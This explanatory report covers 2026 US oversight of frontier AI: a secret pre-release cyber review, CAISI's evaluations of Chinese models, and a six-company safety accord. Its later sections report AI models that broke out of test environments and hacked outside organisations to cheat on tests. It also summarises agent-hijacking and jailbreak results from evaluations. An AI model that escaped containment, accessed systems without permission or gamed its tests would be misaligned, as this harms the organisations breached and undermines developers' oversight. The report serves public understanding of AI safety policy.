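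The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Most of what is known about its contents comes from people who attended the August briefings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model (one whose developer keeps the weights private) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

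This definition does not match the order well. The order bases coverage on a cyber test alone, while "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. The classified threshold might settle whether biological risks count, but a developer that has not been told the threshold can't know how officials will read the definition.

During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who had used them, because a thief who stole a copy would have a dangerous model before anyone had patched the flaws it could exploit. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit nearly finished versions, which makes the results more relevant to what customers will use but leaves less time to fix a serious problem before the planned launch.

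The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. This is a large gap for a policy aimed at hackers, since a developer cannot withdraw weights people have already downloaded. The exclusion also favours open developers, who avoid a delay that their closed competitors may face. A day after Axios reported the exclusion, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

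It is unclear which companies have joined. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. But a company can attend a briefing without promising to submit its models. Many companies with less advanced systems seemed likely to fall outside the framework. Semafor reported that firms that officials had not briefed might also stay away because they knew too little about it.

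Groups that rarely agree criticized the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook known only to technology companies could not protect the public, according to Fortune (2026). In the same article, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the system a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to become more burdensome than Biden's. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and the right was still asking the White House to publish the framework in September, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the briefings.

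Defenders of the secrecy cited national security and said the framework would probably change with the technology. The White House official told Axios that the government did not have to "broadcast" documents just because they were unclassified. The security argument is convincing for the benchmark, because publishing the test questions could show attackers which skills officials fear most and let developers train their models to get a particular score. It is much less convincing for the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, accepted that the benchmark might need to be classified but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". A public description of who reviews a model, how long they have it and what a company can do if it disagrees would not reveal any test questions. If the framework changes, the government could publish the new version.

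### Which releases changed

The best-documented cases of government involvement come from June and July, before the framework was finished.

| Model | What the government did | What happened to the release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June | Imposed export controls, then worked with Anthropic on security | Anthropic took both offline and later made them available again |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June and July | Asked for a limited preview | A small group got access on 26 June, and the general launch followed on 9 July |
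| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, July | Received the model before release | No known change |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, September | Not known | OpenAI released it in phases |

Of these, only GPT-6 Astra came out after the framework was complete. It was the first model OpenAI rated "critical" for cyber capability on its own safety scale. OpenAI first released it to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and had said it would keep the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers. OpenAI's own rating is enough to explain these limits, so the release is weak evidence that the federal framework had any effect.

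GPT-5.6 is a clearer example of how a review can work. Before the launch, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities. The government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI agreed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote publicly on 26 June that the company had planned an open launch but changed this at the government's request, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. On 8 July the administration gave OpenAI what Axios called a "green light" for a broad launch, which took place the next day. The intervention therefore delayed general access by 13 days.

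Accounts differ on how much control the government had during those 13 days. OpenAI's announcement said that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean only that it sent officials a list. But McNeal (2026), in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, reports that Altman told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". If that is accurate, the government had more control than the order called for, since companies and officials were supposed to choose partners together.

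A company in OpenAI's position could decline to cooperate at four points. It could choose not to ask whether its model was covered. If the model was covered, the company could refuse to give officials access, or give access but choose its early customers on its own. It could also listen to the government's concerns and still release the model on the planned date. The order sets no penalty for any of these choices.

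In practice, refusing would have been risky in June 2026. Two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, the export controls had forced Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the order but had to take the models offline. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these controls implicitly threatened every other developer and turned the voluntary programme into a de facto licensing system. It also accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have acted similarly.

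The comparison with licensing is partly right. In June OpenAI waited for the government's agreement before a general launch, as a company would under a licence. But a licensing system would also have published conditions, a formal decision and usually a right of appeal, and OpenAI had none of these. It could legally have refused, but it had no way of knowing what would happen if it did. This arrangement gives officials a lot of influence while they can make a credible threat, but possibly very little otherwise. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (Levi, Ridgway and other Skadden lawyers, 2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become the foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

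### What a cyber test leaves out

A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was poor at exploiting software would not become a covered frontier model under Executive Order 14409, because the order's test is based on hacking ability. The government could still examine the model through CAISI's separate agreements with developers, but it would not have the access period or the joint choice of early users that the order provides. The order's test is narrower than Biden's 2023 definition and the tests recommended in Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, which both included biological weapons.

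The review partly covers loss of control. To escape its computing environment, a model would probably need to find and exploit a weakness in it, and a good cyber benchmark should measure that skill. But the benchmark measures only capability, so a model that reliably stays within its limits could get the same score as one that does not.

The timing of the review is also a problem. According to Forlini, OpenAI confirmed in July 2026 that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed three similar incidents involving its own models. A model could cause such an incident while its developer is still training it or using it internally. The order lets developers consult the government about models still under development, but it ties the access period to a planned release. It does not require developers to report incidents to officials, monitor or contain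 their models, or have a way to shut them down.

The administration defends the order's narrow scope mainly on competitive grounds. In the order, Trump credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to his refusal to stifle it with "overly burdensome regulation". A review of every possible danger would take longer, apply to more models, and give officials more reasons to delay a launch. When Axios asked about the order's narrow focus and CAISI's absence from it, White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied that carrying out the president's AI agenda was "a whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies, implying that one order does not have to deal with every risk.

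Starting with hacking also has a practical advantage, whether or not that influenced officials. Testers can check directly whether a model breaks into a copy of a real system, and the software's maker can then patch the flaw. Neither step has a close equivalent for a biological attack. A month's head start therefore helps defenders more against cyberattacks than against most other dangers.

This is a reasonable argument for starting with cyber capabilities, but it doesn't justify making them the only trigger, because the same reviewers could run existing biological tests during the 30 days without adding to the delay. Addressing loss of control would require a different kind of measure, one that applies while a model is still inside the company.

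## Which federal bodies test and study advanced AI, and what have they found?

Trump's June 2026 order on pre-release reviews left the main decision to the director of the NSA and gave CAISI no role. Yet most of the public evidence on federal testing comes from CAISI, which regularly publishes results for named frontier models. Since 2025 it has published full evaluations only of Chinese models, and it estimates that the best of them are roughly four to eight months behind American ones, depending on the model and the skill. Other agencies run supercomputers, pay for university research or defend networks.

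By late October 2026 CAISI had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change followed Trump's decision to make "super intelligence" the government's term for AI.

### Who does what

| Body | Where it sits | Main work on advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Tests models under voluntary agreements; publishes evaluations and guidance |
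| NSA | Department of War | Decides which models the June order covers, using a classified cyber test |
| CISA | Department of Homeland Security | Helps agencies and infrastructure operators defend their networks |
| National laboratories | Energy Department | Provide supercomputers and scientific expertise, including on nuclear weapons |
| DARPA | Department of War | Named in the AI Action Plan to lead research on interpretability, control and robustness |
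| National Science Foundation | Independent agency | Pays for university research and access to computing |

NIST divides its AI work between CAISI and the older Information Technology Laboratory. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. Three concern trade and competition: spreading AI through the American economy, shaping conditions abroad in favour of American AI, and tracking competition with China. The other two are deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries. Work on loss of control could fit under secure deployment, but NIST does not mention it in the list.

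NIST also runs AI projects that have little to do with the dangers of AI. In July it launched a testbed to compare how well AI models perform in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). In August it joined the Genesis Mission, a national programme led by the Energy Department that uses AI to speed up scientific research. NIST contributes through its centres for AI in manufacturing and in critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

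The Energy Department's laboratories have much more computing power than NIST and plan to add more. In July, Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, asked companies for advice on a centre with 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models. *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* (Smith, 2026) reports that private investors would pay for most of it and that the chipmaker Nvidia has signed on as the main partner. The laboratories also employ nuclear weapons designers, who can help judge whether a model's answer about such weapons is dangerous. Much of what they know is too secret to share with civilian testers.

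### CAISI's agreements with developers

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced new voluntary agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These let federal evaluators examine models before release, including in classified environments, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the new agreements also cover tests after release and joint security research.

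Through these five companies, which did not include Meta, CAISI could get access to most of the leading American models. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models.

The announcement was soon taken down. A single unnamed person familiar with the matter told Axios that CAISI was instructed to remove it while the White House was still working out its own policy. That account concerns the announcement, not the agreements, which CDO Magazine still described as current in an article updated on 5 June, three days after Trump signed the order.

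CAISI's absence from that order is harder to explain than the missing web page. Ilona Cohen, the chief legal officer of the security company HackerOne and a former Obama administration lawyer, told Axios that people would ask whether the government was reducing the centre's role or redefining it. The Commerce Department declined to answer questions. The NSA is an obvious choice to run a secret test of hacking ability. But the need for secrecy is a weaker explanation for leaving out CAISI, which already tested models for hacking ability and had just obtained agreements that allowed classified work.

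As a result, an American developer can take part in two voluntary federal reviews of the same model, one led by the NSA and one by CAISI.

### How a CAISI evaluation works

CAISI has explained its method most fully in its reports on two Chinese models with published weights. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and released the results on 1 May. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI.

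CAISI downloaded the weights of both Chinese models and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, rather than using the companies' online services, which might give different results, especially on safeguards. It reached the American comparison models through cloud services. When it measured what these models could do, it used versions without the outer filters that normally block dangerous requests, because a refusal could otherwise look like a lack of ability.

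CAISI then repeats at least one test for which the developer has published a score. If the scores match, the copy is probably set up correctly.

The main stage is a series of benchmarks. DeepSeek V4's evaluation used nine, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Some consist of exam questions with known answers. In others, the model works as an agent, using software tools over many steps until it finishes the task or uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A larger budget might let the model solve more tasks, so its score may understate what it can do.

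Two of the nine benchmarks were not public, which matters because a model may have seen a public test's questions during training. One of them, CAISI's own PortBench, requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works. CAISI chose the benchmarks before it knew the results, so that it could not pick the ones that made a model look weak.

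To combine the scores, CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory, which educational researchers developed for exams. It treats each AI model as a student with an ability θ and each task as a question with a difficulty δ. The probability p that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of completing it. The chance rises towards 100 per cent as the model's ability increases further above the difficulty. CAISI looks for the values of ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) that best fit all the results, giving each field equal weight. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

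On this scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

Finally, CAISI uses the score to estimate how many months a model is behind American ones, by finding an earlier American model with a similar score. DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

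This figure for the delay depends on the mix of fields tested, because DeepSeek V4 was almost level with GPT-5.5 in mathematics but far behind it on PortBench. CAISI also based the comparison on publicly released models. If American companies have stronger unreleased models, the real gap between the two countries' best systems is larger.

### What CAISI found in Chinese models

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, covering three models, in September 2025. The best of the three, DeepSeek V3.1, scored 89.0 per cent on a broad test of knowledge, close to GPT-5's 89.8. It solved 40 per cent of a set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5 per cent for GPT-5, and 54.8 per cent of a set of real software bugs, compared with 63 per cent. CAISI repeated the three models' scores in its December 2025 report on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

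Kimi K2 Thinking was then the most capable Chinese model, but CAISI considered it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI also measured censorship by checking how often a model's answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 per cent of them in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. This test is part of the work Lutnick assigned CAISI on adversaries' systems, and it has little bearing on whether a model is dangerous.

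CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 shows why governments might want their own tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 looked roughly equal to American models that were two months old. On CAISI's broader set, it was eight months behind. Similarly, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, which Z.ai could not have trained for. Developers everywhere tend to report the tests on which they do well, so neither case proves that a company misled anyone.

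DeepSeek V4 cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI could compare them.

CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the model's release, and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
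|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known software flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

All of these models answer nearly every question on the science and mathematics tests correctly, so those tests barely distinguish them any more. The models differ on long practical tasks. Overall, GLM-5.2 matched an American model from six months earlier, but in hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was only four months older.

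CAISI also examined how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten practical tasks that involved building an attack on software and did not sound malicious. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI also tested resistance to hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2, but when an automated system kept devising new ones, attacks succeeded sooner against it than against the American models.

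Because users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, CAISI treats its results on misuse as a lower bound.

Later in July, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week after the model came out and just before Moonshot planned to release its weights. In one test, models had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines by following a planned route of 32 steps, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole route in one of its ten attempts.

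The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so a real company would probably be harder to attack. The testers could also run only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Small differences in these scores should be treated with caution, because GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench in this report and 21.4 per cent in CAISI's own.

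CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, published on 17 September, found that it was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of the same model, reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, the model's developer, and has an interest in showing that its own models are safer, but its conclusion about the model's hacking ability agrees with CAISI's.

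These results matter for the June order, which is meant to give defenders a head start of a few weeks. If open-weight models reach a given level of hacking ability about four months after the leading American models, defenders have roughly that long to find and fix the flaws such a model could exploit. Claude Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 fit this estimate. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which can also build complete attacks by itself, in August.

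### What is known about American models

CAISI has published far less about American companies' models. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes a joint British and American test of a model before its release, from the time of the AI Safety Institute. The model evaluations listed after Lutnick's reorganisation all concern Chinese systems and include American models only for comparison. The GLM-5.2 report shows that Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at turning flaws into attacks, but does not include what CAISI told Anthropic about it or whether Anthropic changed anything.

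This helps explain a disagreement about whether the centre has stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press reported on 8 November that it had, and that Congress had begun in August to ask why (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026)). That claim is too broad, since the GLM-5.3 assessment came out in September, but it is fair for CAISI's tests of unreleased American models, whose results are not public.

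There are good reasons to keep some of this private. A company might refuse to share an unreleased model if its weaknesses could appear in a government report, and a detailed account of a flaw could help attackers before anyone had fixed it. These reasons weaken once the model is on sale and the company has fixed the flaw. The earlier joint test shows that the government can publish at least some results without ending its cooperation with a developer.

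Private testing can still be useful. OpenAI said that its work with NIST had revealed two previously unknown vulnerabilities in its systems, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but the outside testers combined them with a known hijacking technique. Together, these could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer an OpenAI agent was using and impersonate the agent's user on websites.

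FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the centre under a research agreement announced in February 2025. The government chose the subject. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same answer could help somebody make a useful substance or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67 per cent.

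Scale expected models to refuse more often when a question carried a high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question was dual-use. This suggests that developers should not rely on a model's recognition of a risk to stop it from answering. It does not show that any of the models would enable an attack, because a correct answer to a chemistry question is only one step towards making a weapon.

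The centre's newest publication, issued on 24 November, is draft guidance on uplift studies, which measure that kind of help. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027, so a final version is unlikely before spring. Better methods would also be useful to developers, who already use such studies to decide which safeguards a model needs.

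None of the published evaluations tests directly for loss of control. The GLM-5.2 report covers overall capability, hacking, agent security and safeguards against misuse. The hijacking test comes closest, but in it an outside attacker turns the agent against its user, so it does not measure whether a model would resist its operators without an attacker. In autumn 2026 the centre also issued voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents during AI training and evaluation. These are more relevant to control, and they cover a stage that the June order leaves out.

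### Money and leadership

CAISI receives $10 million a year, according to ABC News. That is about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget. The gap is even greater relative to the work involved, because the United States has a much larger AI industry to keep up with.

Cummings (2026), in *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, puts CAISI's funding in the fiscal year 2026 spending bill much higher, at $55 million. That amount may cover all of NIST's AI work, which extends well beyond CAISI. The ABC News figure is more likely to be right for CAISI itself, because it comes from a later news report on the centre's resources, whereas Cummings was writing on a company blog. Even with $55 million, CAISI would have less money than the British centre.

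In August 2026 the National Science Foundation launched a $100 million programme for regional AI infrastructure (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*). That is ten times CAISI's yearly allocation, though the foundation may spend it over several years. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

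The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements but resigned in July after three months, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head, and the centre still had no permanent director in early November. Other staff have left too. Such departures can badly weaken a testing centre because it relies mostly on its evaluators' experience. Evaluators need to know how to get a model to show its full ability and to notice when a low score comes from a faulty test.

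Officials had also recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics worry that political appointees could soften findings that embarrass the industry or contradict the president. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The centre never had much formal protection, but an informal arrangement makes it harder for outsiders to know who approved or delayed a finding. If the centre published its results on a fixed schedule, interference would be easier to detect.

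### Research on interpretability and control

The AI Action Plan recommended research on interpretability, control and robustness but gave it no funding or deadline. The recommendation therefore did not itself create a programme, and it is a poor guide to what agencies have done since.

DARPA was a sensible choice to lead the work because it funds difficult research at universities and companies. Its Explainable AI programme, which began in 2017, funded work on how AI systems could give reasons for their decisions. But DARPA is a defence agency, so any programme it ran would probably focus on whether soldiers and analysts can rely on a system's output. A programme manager could easily leave out the related question of whether a frontier model might deceive its own developer.

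The National Science Foundation's announcements in the summer of 2026 were about equipment. Its $100 million programme will initially support ten regional hubs. In September it added a centre to help researchers get computing power and other resources, according to Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. This could considerably help interpretability researchers, who usually have to run a model many times and record what happens inside it to study why it behaves as it does. Many university departments cannot afford to do this. But the computers also serve every other kind of AI research, and there is no guarantee that anyone will use them to study control.

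Computing power also does not give academics access to the best models. They can study the internals of an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3, but American companies keep the weights of their strongest systems private. CAISI's agreements with developers include joint research, so it could in principle arrange access for control research, but the agreements concentrate on security and national security risks. UK AISI has gone further on control research through a partnership with Google DeepMind that includes monitoring a model's written reasoning.

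### Does the government have enough people?

As soon as Trump signed the June order, critics pointed out that DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, had gutted the security teams the government would need for testing, according to Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026). They feared that the reviews would reassure the public without changing much about how companies release models. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Axios that a "talent exodus" could leave agencies doing less than the policy promises.

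The White House replied that many agencies share the work, which is a fairly good answer for hacking. The NSA has long experience of finding and exploiting flaws in software, and CISA knows the networks that need protection. The June order also required the government's personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme. CAISI's small budget is therefore a poor measure of the government's total ability to test a model's cyber skills. The NSA's work is secret, though, so outsiders cannot check how many people it has assigned to AI or how good their tests are.

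The answer is less convincing for other dangers. Several departments have biological and chemical experts, but someone has to bring them together, obtain the model and design the test. CAISI's 2025 mission makes it the natural coordinator, but it has $10 million a year and an acting director. For loss of control, there is no such group of experts elsewhere in government. Specialists in that field work mostly for AI companies, universities and a few non-profit organisations.

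The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes using more of those outside specialists, whom a clearinghouse would accredit and fund. The paper argues that claims about the safety of AI systems now rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from testers they have chosen. This overlooks CAISI's work, but CAISI's results for American models mostly stay private, so customers and legislators often have only the company's account. Using outside evaluators would add staff faster than federal hiring would, but they would still need access to unreleased models, which only the developers can grant under the present agreements.

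## What did AI companies promise the White House in September 2026?

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six AI companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, a short agreement with President Trump. They promised to monitor their most capable models, empower an internal team to check that the monitoring works, bring in outside auditors and have a committee of directors oversee all of this. On 3 December they agreed dates for these steps with a new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The first deadline is 31 December 2026.

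The agreement is not legally binding, but it covers what a model does inside the company during training, which Trump's June order on pre-release reviews did not.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, described the summer's incidents in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier’s Future*, writing that AI agents broke out of their closed environments and attacked outside systems to cheat on their tests.

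Until then, most evidence of such behaviour had come from laboratory studies. Bengio and colleagues had named three conditions for a loss of control, and the Hugging Face breach met all three on a small scale. The models were able to hack, they used that ability in a way OpenAI had not intended, and they had the opportunity to do so. The breach was still far less severe than the cases those experts had in mind.

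By the end of September, Anthropic had also reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta had reported a testing incident too. One of OpenAI's disclosures involved Australia's government health insurance scheme, Medicare.

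The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about its models' cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. According to company emails the Times had seen, executives called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The breach also led to a class-action lawsuit against OpenAI in California.

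OpenAI paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and testing its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This second pause was in effect when OpenAI's president signed the accord on 29 September. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI wrote that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

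These incidents did not persuade the administration that it needed new rules. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance said on the day of the signing that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Trump praised the developers' "tremendous self-policing" and told reporters that if anybody used the models for harm, "we are going to nab them", naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies responsible. This approach addresses misuse but does little about the summer's incidents, in which a developer's own model was the intruder.

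### The four layers

Trump published the Joint Commitment on Truth Social. It has one page of text and one of signatures. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* quotes most of the operative wording. The signatories agree that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely, and that companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up "four layers of controls and audits".

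The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. Monitoring capabilities could mean measuring whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Monitoring alignment could mean searching the model's written reasoning and logs for signs of deception, which the test under the June order does not cover.

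The controls must also ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the document's most demanding promise because it requires a result, while nearly all the others require procedures. Three of the six signatories had just disclosed incidents of the kind it rules out. Anthropic's four cases began in testing, which on a strict reading falls outside the monitoring duty, since that duty covers "training and deployment". The hacking clause has no such limit, so a company would have trouble arguing that its test environments are exempt.

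Under the second layer, a company must "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work as intended and that any problems get fixed. If the Times report is right, OpenAI already had employees who saw a problem coming but lacked influence. But the signatories did not specify what power the team should have, so it might be able to stop a training run or might only be able to write a memo.

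The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the same controls work as intended. The fourth is an independent committee of the board of directors. It receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and it must ensure that the company deals with what they find. In principle, this gives worried staff a route to the directors. The committee's independence may be weak where one person controls most of the shareholder votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, because that person can replace the directors.

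Listed companies already handle their accounts roughly this way. Managers run the financial controls, internal auditors check them, an outside firm examines the books, and an audit committee of directors hears from both sets of auditors. This works tolerably well in accounting partly because accountants have detailed public standards to audit against, which frontier AI does not yet have.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and committed to them either way.

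These promises are more about who checks a company's work, and less about particular tasks, than the ones companies made to Biden in 2023. The Associated Press pointed out in 2023 that nobody knew who would audit the technology, and the new agreement at least assigns that job. However, none of its four layers mentions protecting model weights, publishing a model's limits or sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments, all of which were in the 2023 pledges.

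The agreement also does not address the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Before the meeting, technology executives had suggested that developers should slow down or risk losing control of the technology, according to Free Press Journal. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who had been the most outspoken, repeated after signing that AI has "very real risks" and said ways of addressing them were still under discussion.

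### Who signed

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Trump also signed, though the government has no duties under the four layers. Nvidia is an unusual signatory because it mainly makes chips, while most of the frontier models that worry officials come from the other five companies.

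Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Both had joined the 2023 commitments, and Microsoft had agreed in May 2026 to let CAISI test its models. Both also sell other developers' models through their cloud services. It is unclear whether a signatory's promise to monitor a model during deployment still applies when a non-signatory runs it for customers.

### Executive Order 14434

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in letters, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes. Agencies do not have to rewrite existing regulations, contracts or grants.

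The order defines the new term "super intelligence" using the definition of AI that Congress adopted in 2020, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. Under this definition, even a spam filter probably counts. Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, so officials who want to discuss the danger of such AI now need a different term.

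The change has little legal effect for now, but it may have more later because the order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose a statutory definition of super intelligence and any changes to existing laws that refer to AI (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). That period ended on 28 November. A new definition could affect any federal programme whose authority depends on the old one. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), expects the proposal to affect the statutes behind NIST's work on AI standards, among others. It also warns that federal terminology could diverge from the terms used in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes.

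### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on Sunday 4 October, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Four officials lead it:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is the chair.
- Andrew Ferguson, a vice chair, heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies over deceptive public statements.
- Scott Kupor, a vice chair, runs the government's personnel office.
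- Emil Michael, a vice chair, is an undersecretary in the Department of War.

None of them comes from the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI. Clayton has some relevant experience outside intelligence. In Trump's first term, he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees financial reporting by listed companies.

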